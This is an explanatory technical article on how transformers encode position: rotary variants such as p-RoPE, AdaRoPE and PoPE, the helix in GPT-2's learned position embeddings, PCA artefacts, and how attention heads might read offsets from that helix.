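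In 2026 Google adopted p-RoPE in the global layers of its Gemma 4 models. According to the model card *Gemma 4 31B*, these layers cover the whole text and alternate with local layers, in which tokens attend only to nearby text. A guide to the models by Grootendorst describes p-RoPE as RoPE with the low frequencies pruned, although the coordinates those frequencies would have rotated still contribute to the attention score.

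Gemma 4's global layers rotate only a quarter of their planes and use a base of 1,000,000. Every rotating plane therefore has a period of less than about 200 tokens, and the other three-quarters can match content equally well at any distance. This leaves a larger share of planes unrotated than the setting that worked best in Barbero and colleagues' experiments, but Gemma 4's local layers still use ordinary RoPE and can supply much of the information about nearby positions.

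Google's choice shows that a production model can work with most of the planes in its global layers unrotated. It doesn't isolate the effect of p-RoPE, because those layers also use the same vectors for keys and values. Urrutia and colleagues mention an earlier 2025 design by Yang and colleagues that alternated full RoPE layers with NoPE layers and improved question answering.

### Letting each head learn its frequencies

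If heads have different functions, each may benefit from its own set of frequencies. AdaRoPE lets every head learn how fast each of its planes rotates during training. It also gives each head a learned factor that multiplies its scores and can grow with the length of the text. Heads that share keys also share frequencies. The method adds only about 10,000 to 50,000 parameters.

The researchers first compared learned and fixed frequencies in their one-head model, which had to attend to a window of a given width. With standard frequencies and a window of 32 tokens, the head mainly used one of its four planes. With learned frequencies, it used all four, and its accuracy was much higher across a range of window widths.

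In the language models, AdaRoPE reduced the loss by an average of 0.016 compared with ordinary RoPE and raised accuracy on the seven tests by an average of 0.9 percentage points. But in three of the four models, the scheme with some frequencies set to zero achieved at least 80 percent of AdaRoPE's reduction in loss. Most of AdaRoPE's advantage in loss over that scheme comes from the fourth model, the smaller Llama design.

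A second set of runs with that model separates the learned frequencies from the learned scaling:

| Version of the 430M Llama design | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 2.692 | 50.65% |
| Learned frequencies without learned scaling | 2.683 | 50.77% |
| One learned set of frequencies for all heads, with scaling | 2.685 | 50.90% |
| Full AdaRoPE | 2.663 | 51.23% |

Without the scaling, learned frequencies lowered the loss by only 0.009. With it, separate frequencies for each head lowered the loss by 0.022 compared with a shared set. These results support giving heads different frequencies, mostly in combination with different score scales. A head that must find one token among thousands needs larger differences between scores than a head that averages over the whole text.

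The learned frequencies were slower on average in deeper layers. This is consistent with Urrutia and colleagues' finding that Gemma 2 2B shows positional behaviour mainly in early layers and symbolic behaviour mainly in late ones.

### Separating content from position

p-RoPE and AdaRoPE change how fast the planes turn. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings*, argue that RoPE has a different problem. A token's content can affect the phase of each plane's wave as well as its height, so it can change both how strongly a plane responds and which offset it prefers.

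A given change in phase moves the peak further in a slower plane. If a key's angle changes by 0.1 radians, the peak moves by a tenth of a token in the fastest plane, but by 1,000 tokens in a plane that turns by 0.0001 radians per token. Two keys with slightly different content can therefore peak at very different distances in a slow plane.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' alternative, PoPE, uses content only to set the height of each wave. It treats every coordinate of the query and key as a separate length and gives it its own frequency, so a head with $d$ coordinates has $d$ waves instead of $d/2$. Before scaling, the score is

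$$\sum_{c=1}^{d} \ln(1+e^{q_c})\,\ln(1+e^{k_c})\,\cos(\omega_c r - \delta_c)$$

The logarithms, known as softplus functions, turn the coordinates into positive numbers. The phase $\delta_c$ is a constant that the head learns during training and applies to all tokens. A token's content can therefore strengthen or weaken a wave but can't shift its peak or turn it upside down.

The researchers tested the two schemes on a task that requires finding a letter by content and then moving from it by position. The model receives a string of 20 to 40 different letters, one letter from the string and a number between −15 and 15. It must return the letter that many places away from the given one. In the string "NZTUIGWkXFrhCJDzscat", for example, the letter N and the number +4 give the answer I.

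After training on a million examples, eight-layer models with RoPE averaged 11 percent accuracy over three runs, while those with PoPE averaged 95 percent. Picking a random letter from the string would be right 2.5 to 5 percent of the time. These results don't show that RoPE models can't represent the solution, because they might have learned it with longer training or different settings.

The differences were much smaller in models of ordinary text. In a model with 253 million parameters, PoPE reduced perplexity by about 1.7 percent, from 18.88 to 18.55. Average accuracy on six language tests rose from 45.3 to 46.2 percent in the smallest model and from 51.8 to 52.5 percent in the largest, which had 774 million parameters, but stayed at 48.8 percent in the middle one. PoPE also improved predictions of music and human DNA. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose music and DNA because precise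 position seemed especially important in them, and were less sure that language would benefit.

Besides separating content from position, PoPE doubles the number of frequencies and replaces the ordinary dot product with one between positive lengths, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the separation. In the smallest model, perplexity was 21.33 with the full method, 21.42 without the learned phases and 21.57 without softplus. Without softplus, lengths can be negative, which lets content turn a wave upside down again, so the higher perplexity gives some support to the idea that separating content from position helps.

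PoPE models also performed better on long texts. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained PoPE and RoPE models on 1,024 tokens and tested them on up to 10,240 without further training. The RoPE models became much worse as the texts grew longer, and the larger ones deteriorated more. The PoPE models remained largely stable even though they also have slowly rotating planes, so slow rotation alone doesn't explain RoPE's failure at these lengths. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the failure to content-dependent phases in RoPE's slow planes, whose effects appear only on texts longer than those used in training.

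The models also used different frequencies. The RoPE models had long queries and keys in only a few planes and made little use of the fastest ones. The PoPE models had large values in the fastest waves in every layer after the first. Barbero and colleagues had suggested that training shrinks vectors in fast planes because what those planes contribute resembles noise, but the PoPE result suggests that models can use fast waves more widely when content doesn't shift them. Softplus may account for part of the difference, because it turns a coordinate of zero into a length of 0.69, so an unused wave still contributes by default.

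### Changing frequencies without retraining the head

A model trained from scratch with new frequencies also develops new heads, so its performance is limited evidence about the heads in an existing model. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with no rotation in the fastest quarter of the planes. This removed rotations that Gemma 7B's previous-token and diagonal heads rely on, yet Wikipedia perplexity didn't rise. Gemma 7B's own heads might still fail if those planes stopped rotating. The new model could have learned to track position in other ways, just as Li's small models learned induction after a penalty had removed the usual angle difference between queries and keys.

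Retraining can show whether a model needs a certain set of frequencies to perform well. To find out what an existing head needs, researchers have to keep its weights and change its frequencies. Shi and colleagues did this by stopping the rotation of individual planes in trained heads and measuring the effect on attention.

*AdaRoPE* includes a related experiment on whole models. The researchers kept all the original weights of Llama-3-8B, which could handle 8,000 tokens, and trained only the frequencies and score scales. They used 100 samples from a collection of books and aimed for a length of 64,000 tokens. For comparison, they used YaRN, a standard method that slows the planes according to the same rule in every head. RULER, a set of long-text tasks, gave these scores:

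| Text length | Original model | YaRN | AdaRoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 82.4 | 75.8 | 82.1 |
| 16,000 | – | 71.1 | 77.9 |
| 32,000 | – | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| 64,000 | – | 12.8 | 51.9 |

The matrices that produce queries and keys were the same in all three cases. Existing heads can therefore work over much longer distances when their rotation speeds and score scales change, and adjusting each head separately works better than applying one rule to all of them. Most of the learned frequency changes relative to YaRN were in the slow planes.

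The Llama results don't separate the effect of the frequencies from that of the score scales. The researchers did separate them in SmolLM-2-1.7B, a smaller model that scored only 15.8 at 64,000 tokens with the full method. Its score fell to 13.1 with YaRN's fixed frequencies and to 10.0 with YaRN's fixed scaling, so the method's frequencies and scaling both contributed. RULER measures the whole model's output, so finding out which heads benefited from the new frequencies would require testing them one at a time.

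## What is the helix in GPT-2's position embeddings, and how well established is it?

The smallest GPT-2 model has 1,024 position vectors, each with 768 coordinates learned during training. Most of the variation among these vectors follows a helix, even though GPT-2's designers fixed no rotation speeds and training could have produced almost any arrangement.

### The curve in nine GPT-2 models

Adam Yedidia described the helix in a blog post. In the smallest GPT-2, the first three principal components account for about 90 percent of the variance of the position vectors. An exact helix has the form

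$$p_m = c + R\cos(\omega m)\,u_1 + R\sin(\omega m)\,u_2 + h m\,u_3$$

Here $c$ is a fixed vector, and $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The radius is $R$, and each step forward in the text turns the point by the angle $\omega$ and moves it a distance $h$ along the axis. The squared distance between two points is

$$|p_i - p_j|^2 = 2R^2\big(1 - \cos\omega(i-j)\big) + h^2(i-j)^2$$

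which depends only on the offset.

The formula also accounts for two patterns that people had noticed before Yedidia's post. Many individual coordinates of the position vectors look like sine waves when plotted against position, which fits a helix because each of its coordinates is a sine wave added to a straight line. The cosine similarity between position vectors also rises and falls periodically.

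Yedidia compared nine models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers trained with the same design. Eight have a clear helix, while GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four, is only slightly helix-like. The Stanford curves have more turns than OpenAI's and are less regular, and three directions capture less of their variance. Stanford trained its models on different text, and the training may have differed in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison what determines the number of turns.

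The first and last positions don't fit the curve. Yedidia left position 0 out of the plots because its vector is always an outlier. That position holds the start marker, which can attend only to itself. Position 1,023, the last one, is also an outlier, and Yedidia didn't know why. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, a blog post about a much smaller model that also learned a helix, found the last vector near the centre of the plot and suggested that its value might not matter, because no later token can attend to it. If GPT-2's training code scores only predictions of tokens inside the same block of 1,024, then no prediction is scored at the last position either, and its vector has no effect on the loss. Minimizing the loss would then not move the vector onto the curve.

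The first hundred or so positions are a milder exception in OpenAI's models, where the early end of the helix looks frayed. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 vectors and ran PCA again, the fraying disappeared and the three directions accounted for considerably more of the variance. A separate PCA of the first 100 positions showed that these vectors are further apart in OpenAI's models. The early vectors therefore seem to vary partly along different directions from the rest. Dropping them made little difference to the results for the Stanford models.

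### Position and content in separate directions

GPT-2 adds position vectors to token vectors, and the two are almost perpendicular, which helps keep them distinguishable in the sum. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the largest cosine similarity between any token embedding and any position embedding is 0.15. Random directions in 768 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, but across the roughly 50 million pairs of a token and a position, chance would produce a maximum of about 0.2. Training therefore seems to have kept the two at least as separate as chance would, even though the position vectors share a few directions that many token vectors could also have used.

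Beyond the first layer, heads and feed-forward networks have added their own outputs to the residual stream, so the embedding table no longer shows how the model represents position. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, recover the positional part by averaging. They write the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

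where $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The positional part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The last term is whatever remains. With 6,400 texts, the effects of particular words largely cancel in $\mathrm{pos}_t$.

Song and Zhong applied this to the smallest GPT-2, using texts of 512 tokens. The positional parts formed a smooth, spiral-like curve in nearly every layer. They were also almost perpendicular to the context parts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. The curve had a similar shape for code as for ordinary text.

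They also divided the positional part's largest spread along any single direction by that of the complete vectors. The ratio is at least 0.97 from the input to layer 8, so the direction in which GPT-2's residual stream varies most is mainly a positional one. It then falls to 0.84, 0.63 and 0.48 in the next three layers and to 0.08 in the last, where the model is about to predict the next token and position is of little further use. Content varies along hundreds of other directions, so a ratio of 0.97 doesn't mean that position accounts for 97 percent of all variation.

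Each layer might rebuild the curve, or the residual stream might simply carry it forward. Song and Zhong argue against the second possibility because the average length of GPT-2's vectors grows about elevenfold in the first layer and 110-fold by the last, and the vectors after the first layer are almost perpendicular to those at the input. But these measurements are of complete vectors. If the first layer added the same very large vector to every token, the complete vectors would change direction almost entirely while the positional differences between them stayed the same. Comparing $\mathrm{pos}_t$ before and after the first layer would be a better test.

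A statistical method for separating signal from noise found about 15 meaningful directions in the positional part at GPT-2's input, so the helix is only the largest part of the structure. The helix also turns slowly. When Song and Zhong broke down the similarities between positions into waves, at least 95 percent of the squared total came from waves that complete at most one and a half cycles over 512 tokens. That implies at least 340 tokens per turn, or less than 0.02 radians per token. The fastest RoPE plane turns more than fifty times as quickly. Neighbouring positions therefore lie very close together on the helix, and the smaller directions may matter to a head that has to tell them apart.

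### Do other models learn the same curve?

The position vectors that models learn can differ considerably from the original transformer's fixed sinusoids. Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's vectors vary more smoothly with position than the sinusoids, occupy fewer directions and have weaker high-frequency components. Learned vectors also differ considerably between models. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared the cosine similarities between position vectors across several model families that learn them. If the vectors formed a helix with several turns, this similarity would rise and fall as the distance between positions grew.

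| Family | Clearly periodic | Little or no periodic pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All sizes | None |
| OPT, trained on general text | 350M | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B |
| Galactica, trained on academic papers | 125M, 1.3B | 6.7B |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The largest Galactica model has the simplest pattern, in which similarity mostly just declines with distance, but in the OPT family the smallest model also lacks periodicity. The two measures disagree for GPT-2 XL, whose similarities are periodic although its three-dimensional plot isn't a clear helix. Several circles of different frequencies would produce this result, because each would add a wave to the similarity but a three-dimensional plot couldn't display them all.

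Training data seems to affect the periodicity. Luo and Love examined CodeParrot, which uses GPT-2's design but was trained on Python code. Its 110-million-parameter version is periodic in a different way from the GPT-2 of similar size, and its 1.5-billion-parameter version differs from both. They also examined three models with the smallest GPT-2's design that were trained on neuroscience articles, one each with the text in normal, reversed and permuted order. In all three, similarity declined weakly up to an offset of about 450, dipped below zero and returned to zero, without GPT-2's strong oscillation.

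*What do learned positional embeddings look like?* (Halvdansson, 2025) describes a model with 89 million parameters and 256 positions, trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Its position embeddings also lack the clean waves. Nearby positions have similar vectors, and the similarity declines with distance, but individual coordinates are much more jagged than sine waves.

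Song and Zhong also trained a four-layer model only on addition problems, and its positional part wasn't smooth. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for about half of the pattern of similarities between positions, compared with more than 99 percent in GPT-2, even though the addition texts had at most 33 characters and so ten frequencies were a much larger share of those available. Neighbouring characters in an addition problem can have quite different roles, such as a digit and a plus sign, so there is less reason for their positions to have similar vectors.

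Smooth position vectors are thus common in language models but not universal, and a clear helix is less common. The helix appears regularly in GPT-2 models from two groups, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, this doesn't show that every transformer with learned position embeddings develops one.

### Would PCA produce a helix anyway?

PCA can produce waves from data that don't contain any. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that this happens with signals that vary smoothly over time, or that have the same shape but start at different times. Shinn called the oscillating principal components "phantom oscillations". Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, describe the same problem in genetics, where genetic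 similarity between neighboring populations produces periodic shapes in maps of the principal components. These shapes can obscure the traces of real migrations.

If the similarity between two vectors in a sequence depends only on the offset between their positions, the principal components of the sequence are approximately waves, whatever the vectors represent. Each row of the similarity matrix is then a shifted copy of the others, apart from the ends. Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so multiplying a wave by this matrix gives another wave of the same frequency. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) makes this point about small patches of photographs, whose principal components resemble sine waves because image statistics are much the same everywhere, not because of anything in the structure of the images.

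A random walk shows how far this can go. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves by an independent random step each time. If the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component $k$ accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, and the walk's coordinate along it at step $t$ of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$:

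| Component | Share of variance | Cycles over the whole walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | ½ |
| 2 | 15% | 1 |
| 3 | 7% | 1½ |

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The first three components of such a walk account for 83 percent of its variance, so GPT-2's 90 percent is weak evidence of anything special. The comparison is rough, though, because GPT-2 has fewer dimensions than positions.

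The shape of the curve is more informative. In the random walk, every component has its own frequency. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. In three dimensions, the curve advances along the first component while the other two trace a lopsided loop of about one and a quarter turns. Someone could mistake this curve for a short piece of a helix, but not for a helix with several even turns. A round helix needs two components that have the same frequency, are a quarter of a cycle apart, and have similar variance.

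*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, uses this kind of difference to distinguish real structure from phantom oscillations. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, and the lower-frequency components have more variance. By that standard, GPT-2's clearest helices aren't ordinary phantoms. The periodic similarities are independent evidence for this, because Luo and Love calculated them from the position vectors without PCA, and such periodicity wouldn't appear if similarity only declined with distance.

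What PCA can't reveal is why the similarities have this form. Song and Zhong prove that smoothness alone goes a long way. Let $G$ be the table of cosine similarities between the positional parts of $T$ positions. Their theorem says that some table $\hat G$, built from only $k$ low-frequency waves, comes close to it:

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\big\|G - \hat G\big\| \;\le\; \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,D_m$$

The norm on the left measures the largest effect the error can have along any direction, and $D_m$ measures how sharply the similarities change from one position to the next, taking differences $m$ times in each direction. If $D_m$ is moderate, a few slow waves are enough to approximate the similarities. So once training has made the vectors smooth, they trace a gently curving path in a few dimensions, even if no head uses a rotation. The theorem doesn't imply that two of the waves will pair up into a circle.

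### What would show that the model uses a rotation?

Rotating a helix by $\omega$ about its axis and sliding it along by $h$ takes every position's vector to the next one, which would be useful to a head. A movement of this kind exists whenever the distances between points depend only on the offset. The points from 0 to 1,022 then have the same mutual distances as the points from 1 to 1,023, and two sets of points with equal distances always match after a rotation or reflection and a shift.

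A single rigid movement also takes each point of a random walk approximately to the next, even though a random walk does not use rotations. In a space with enough dimensions, independent steps are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points is approximately proportional to the number of steps between them. But the movement has to rotate many planes at once. It no longer works if we keep only the first three components, because these are waves of different frequencies and a rotation needs two waves of the same frequency. GPT-2's helix is distinctive because a rotation in one plane and a shift along one axis are nearly enough.

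A first test is to fit one rotation and shift in the three plotted dimensions using half of the positions, and check how well it predicts the other half. The test should use jumps of perhaps 100 positions, because neighbouring vectors are so close together that predicting no movement at all would be fairly accurate.

Passing this test would show that the embeddings allow a head to use a rotation, but not that any head does. Song and Zhong examined the heads' weights and found that the query-key maps of many GPT-2 heads have large entries concentrated in roughly the first 20 positional directions. This shows that heads read position from that part of the residual stream, but a map can read those directions without rotating them. To show that a head uses a rotation, we would also need to know whether its map pairs each query with a key a fixed angle away.

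Experiments on attention would be even more direct. A researcher could move one token's position vector along the helix, leave its content alone, and check whether attention shifts by the predicted number of tokens. Deleting the three helix directions while keeping the others would show whether a head needs the helix. Frichot and colleagues' remedy for genetic maps is to model the similarity due to distance and remove it before looking for other structure. That is less useful here because the distances between the vectors determine the helix completely, so removing everything that depends on distance would remove the helix too.

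### Proposed explanations

Yedidia did not explain what causes the helix. The most common suggestion is that training favours it because one fixed transformation can then move attention by the same number of tokens anywhere in the text. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* offers this as a presumption. It fits what we know about heads, since many of them need offsets and GPT-2 has no other explicit source of position. But it remains a conjecture, and the calculation that makes it plausible also allows shapes other than a helix.

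A straight line can be ruled out. If position moved the vectors along a line, then for a fixed query the positional part of the score would rise or fall steadily with the key's position. A head could favour the earliest tokens or the latest ones, but it couldn't prefer the previous token to both of its neighbours. Some curvature is necessary, though a parabola has enough. Suppose one direction stores the position $j$ and another stores $j^2$. A query at position $i$ can produce the score

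$$2(i - r)\,j - j^2 = -\big(j - (i - r)\big)^2 + (i - r)^2$$

The last term is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect the softmax, and the score is highest at offset $r$. One fixed query-key map works for all positions. The need to find offsets therefore explains why the vectors don't lie on a line, but not why they circle.

Layer normalization may supply the missing reason. Before each head, GPT-2 rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard length. In the first layer, apart from constants, a token vector $t$ and a position vector $p_i$ become

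$$\frac{t + p_i}{|t + p_i|} \approx \frac{t + p_i}{\sqrt{|t|^2 + |p_i|^2}}$$

where the approximation uses the fact that the two are nearly perpendicular. If position vectors varied in length, the same word would reach the head with its content scaled differently at different places. For a token vector of length 4, a position vector of length 3 leaves the content part at 0.8 of the total length, while one of length 8 reduces it to 0.45. On a parabola, lengths would vary greatly from one end of the text to the other. On a circle around the origin they wouldn't vary at all.

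Gibson measured the lengths of the position vectors in the small, medium and large GPT-2 models and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. Gibson argues that stable lengths help the model keep content and position apart, but the claim that training stabilized them for this reason is a hypothesis. With constant $|p_i|$, the scale of the content no longer depends on position, but the scale of the position still depends on the token. For example, if the token and position vectors are perpendicular, a position vector of length 3 is 0.6 times as long as their sum when the token vector has length 4, and 0.71 times as long when the token vector has length 3.

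Stable lengths can arise without any such benefit. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk with a constant pull towards the origin. In many dimensions, this walk moves outwards until the pull balances the random steps, then wanders at a nearly fixed distance from the origin, and its principal components are still waves. We'd therefore expect near-constant length and wave-like components from many smooth, high-dimensional sequences, with or without layer normalization.

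Stable lengths don't lead directly to a helix either. The ends of an exact helix centred on the origin are further from the origin than its middle, so the lengths stay constant only if the radius shrinks towards the ends or the directions outside the plot make up the difference. The advance along the axis plausibly serves to separate distant positions, which would fall on the same point if the curve were a circle with more than one turn. Luo and Love suggest that the oscillations may help a model distinguish positions, especially distant ones, but consider it equally possible that the oscillations are an artefact of training.

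Song and Zhong instead argue that smooth position vectors reflect natural language, in which nearby words tend to matter most, and that smoothness makes heads attend locally. The model trained on addition is evidence that the data plays a role. But the neuroscience model trained on permuted text developed the same weak decline in similarity as the one trained on normal text, so that decline doesn't require ordinary word order. GPT-2's much stronger oscillation may still depend on it. Training copies of GPT-2 that differ only in the order of their text, or only in whether they normalize vectors before each head, would separate these explanations better than further plots of finished models.

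## How could a head read a distance off a helix?

For each query, a head scores the keys by taking their dot products with a single vector. If the position vectors lie on an exact helix, the positional part of these scores can only be a wave, a straight ramp or a combination of the two. The wave and the ramp can each depend only on the offset between query and key, as RoPE's scores do. But GPT-2's helix turns so slowly that neighbouring tokens get almost the same score.

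### What the query-key map can compute

Leaving out its fixed centre, a helix of radius $\rho$ gives position $m$ the vector

$$p_m = (\rho\cos\omega m,\ \rho\sin\omega m,\ hm)$$

As with sinusoidal embeddings, a query-key map $M$ that rotates the circle can favour any offset. If it ignores the axis, turns the circular part of each key by an angle $\omega k$ and multiplies it by a gain $g$ (which here includes the division by $\sqrt d$), the positional score at offset $r$ is

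$$p_i^\top M p_j = g\rho^2\cos\big(\omega(r-k)\big)$$

A single rotary plane contributes a score of the same form. On the helix, however, the position vectors are already rotated, so the map only has to add the fixed angle that sets the preferred offset.

Training need not produce such a map. Any two-by-two matrix is the sum of a scaled rotation and a scaled reflection, and the reflection contributes a term proportional to $\cos(\omega(i+j)-\beta)$ for some angle $\beta$, which depends on the sum of the two positions. If a head using only the reflection scores key 90 highest at query 100, it scores key 89 highest at query 101, so its highest-scoring key moves backwards as the text advances.

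The axis can add a term that rises linearly with the key's position $j$. Multiplying the query's axis coordinate by the key's gives $h^2ij$, whose slope grows with the query's position $i$, so it is ten times as steep for a query at position 1,000 as for one at position 100.

A ramp with a constant slope needs a part of the query that is the same at every position. GPT-2 has one, because it adds a learned bias to each query. If this constant part has a component $b$ along the axis, it contributes

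$$bhj = bhi - bhr$$

The term $bhi$ is the same for all keys, so the softmax cancels it, leaving a penalty proportional to distance, as in ALiBi. GPT-2 also adds a learned bias to each key, but its dot product with the query depends only on the query. The key bias therefore has no effect on attention, as Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*.

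The table lists everything a head can compute from an ideal helix, leaving out the constants that multiply each term:

| Part of the query | Part of the key | Term in the score | Depends on offset alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Circle, rotated | $\cos(\omega(r-k))$ | Yes |
| Circle | Circle, reflected | $\cos(\omega(i+j)-\beta)$ | No |
| Circle | Axis | $j\cos(\omega i-\beta)$ | No |
| Axis | Circle | $i\cos(\omega j-\beta)$ | No |
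| Axis | Axis | $ij$ | No |
| Constant | Circle | $\cos(\omega j-\beta)$ | No |
| Constant | Axis | $j$ | Yes, after the softmax |

Of the twelve adjustable numbers in these terms, only three belong to terms that depend on the offset alone: the height and phase of the rotated wave, and the slope of the constant ramp. Even a very simple map can give a score that depends on more than the offset. Halvdansson notes that if $M$ is the identity, the positional term is the table of dot products between position vectors. On an ideal helix that table is $\rho^2\cos\omega r + h^2ij$, which adds a ramp that steepens along the text to a function of the offset.

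### Pointing at the target or reading along the curve

The obvious way to attend to a chosen offset is for the map to turn each query's vector towards the target key's position on the circle, but this gives the keys on either side almost the same score as the target. The score follows a wave that peaks at the target, and a wave is nearly flat around its peak.

Alternatively, the head can use a vector that runs along the tangent to the circle, in the direction of later positions. With the tangent taken at the query's own position, the score is

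$$g\rho^2\sin\big(\omega(j-i)\big) = -g\rho^2\sin\omega r$$

This is also a rotation of the helix, with an extra quarter turn. It puts nearby keys on the steepest part of the wave, where each key scores higher than the one before it. The highest-scoring keys lie ahead of the query, and the causal mask removes them.

How much this matters depends on the number of turns. An illustrative calculation can assume two turns over GPT-2's 1,024 positions, which makes $\omega$ about 0.0123 radians per token, and a radius of 1. The last column gives the gain a head needs for a gap of one unit between adjacent tokens, which lets the higher-scoring token get 2.7 times as much weight as its neighbour:

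| Reading | Gap between adjacent tokens at a gain of 1 | Gain needed for a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helix, pointing | 0.000075 | about 13,300 |
| Helix, along the tangent | 0.0123 | about 81 |
| Fastest rotary plane, pointing | 0.46 | about 2.2 |

Over one token, a wave with a frequency of $\omega$ radians per token falls by about $\omega^2/2$ from its crest and changes by about $\omega$ where it is steepest. When $\omega$ is 1, these changes differ only by a factor of about two, so a RoPE head can point with its fastest plane. When $\omega$ is 0.0123, pointing, which uses the crest, is about 160 times less sensitive than reading along the tangent, which uses the steepest part.

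Two turns is an assumption. Song and Zhong's analysis of the slow waves in GPT-2 suggests at most about three. With three turns, the two gains for the helix fall to about 5,900 and 54, and with one turn they rise to about 53,000 and 163, but the conclusion is the same. At two turns, the helix's circle would rotate more slowly than 31 of the 64 planes in a 128-coordinate RoPE head with base 10,000, and a previous-token head relies mostly on the fastest of those.

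Pointing also requires a very precise map. One token corresponds to 0.7 degrees on the circle, compared with 57 degrees in the fastest rotary plane, so an error of one degree in the learned rotation moves the preferred offset by about one and a half tokens.

### Why the tangent isn't enough for a previous-token head

A head that reads along the tangent ranks the nearest keys correctly, but the current token comes first and the previous token second. No other choice of angle solves this cheaply. For a fixed query, an ideal helix can only produce a wave of some height $A$ plus a ramp. Write $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the scores at offsets 0, 1 and 2. The ramp changes by equal amounts at each step, so it drops out of the comparison

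$$2s_1 - s_0 - s_2 = 2A\cos(\omega+\phi)\,(1-\cos\omega) \le 2A(1-\cos\omega)$$

where $\phi$ is the wave's phase. If the previous token outscores both of its neighbours by at least 1, the left-hand side is at least 2. The height $A$ must then be at least $1/(1-\cos\omega)$, which is the 13,300 that pointing needs. A diagonal head avoids the problem because its target has only one visible neighbour. A previous-token head with a moderate gain needs some other way to lower the current token's score, or position information that varies faster than the helix.

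The tangent reading has a second weakness at long range. The wave repeats every 512 tokens, so keys between 256 and 512 tokens back score higher than the current token. With a gain of 81, the key 384 tokens back would score 81 units higher and take essentially all the attention. If the wave separates adjacent tokens by one unit, adding a constant ramp that lowers scores by about 0.22 per token of distance keeps the current token's score highest at every length up to 1,024.

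A head could also use the ramp by itself. If the helix were as long as it is wide, each token would advance by about 0.002 along the axis, so a gap of one unit between adjacent tokens would need a gain of about 510. The ramp is less sensitive than the tangent for nearby tokens, but it never repeats. A head could therefore use a wave mainly at short range and the ramp at long range.

### What the ideal helix leaves out

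Because GPT-2 adds position vectors to token vectors, a head that reads a direction in the helix also picks up whatever part of the token vector lies along it. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036, so a token vector as long as the helix's radius, and with no special relation to the helix, would typically change the reading by 0.036. That is an error of three tokens for a head that reads along the tangent, and nearly 500 times the gap between neighbours for a head that points. Raising the gain doesn't help, because it multiplies the error too. For an accurate reading, token vectors would have to overlap less with the helix's directions than random vectors do, or the head would have to average out the errors.

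Layer normalization adds another complication. It divides the combined vector at each position by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which turns the rotated wave into

$$\frac{g\rho^2\cos\big(\omega(r-k)\big)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

The query's $\sigma_i$ is the same for all keys, so it makes the head's attention more or less concentrated but doesn't change the order of the positional scores. The key's $\sigma_j$ varies with the token. Kamoda and colleagues found that rarer tokens have embeddings with more variance (the rank correlation between variance and frequency was −0.63). Normalization therefore shrinks the positional part of a rare token's key more than it shrinks a common token's.

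Reading along the tangent is also less sensitive to changes in scale. When a head points, nearby keys score close to the maximum, so a one percent change in scale moves their scores by 0.01, more than 100 times the gap between neighbours' scores. Reading along the tangent gives nearby keys scores close to zero, so the same change moves the previous token's score by only a hundredth of the gap.

The ideal case also omits the position vectors' smaller components. One of these could sharpen a head's reading considerably if it varied quickly. Suppose the vectors also circle in another plane, with only 5 percent of the helix's radius but turning by half a radian per token. Pointing in that plane separates adjacent tokens by

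$$0.05^2\,(1-\cos 0.5) \approx 0.0003$$

which is four times what pointing at the main circle achieves, although the small circle has only a four-hundredth of the main circle's variance. A plot of the first three principal components wouldn't show it. Whether GPT-2 has such a component is an empirical question, and the strong dominance of slow waves in Song and Zhong's results suggests that any fast ones are weak.

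### What GPT-2's first layer computes

Kamoda and colleagues calculated the attention scores in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model directly from its weights. They split each score into six terms. Four are the usual products of content and position, and the other two come from the constant part of the query. Unlike most earlier analyses, theirs included layer normalization.

Kamoda and colleagues describe heads 1 and 7 most closely. In both, the constant part of the query produces a nearly straight ramp that favours later keys, and the product of the two position vectors produces a wave that also tends to favour nearby keys. These are the two kinds of offset-dependent term that an ideal helix allows. Kamoda and colleagues compare the ramp to ALiBi and the wave to sinusoidal and rotary encodings, but they don't trace either to the helix. The helix's axis is a natural source for the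 ramp, but a direction outside the three main ones could also produce it.

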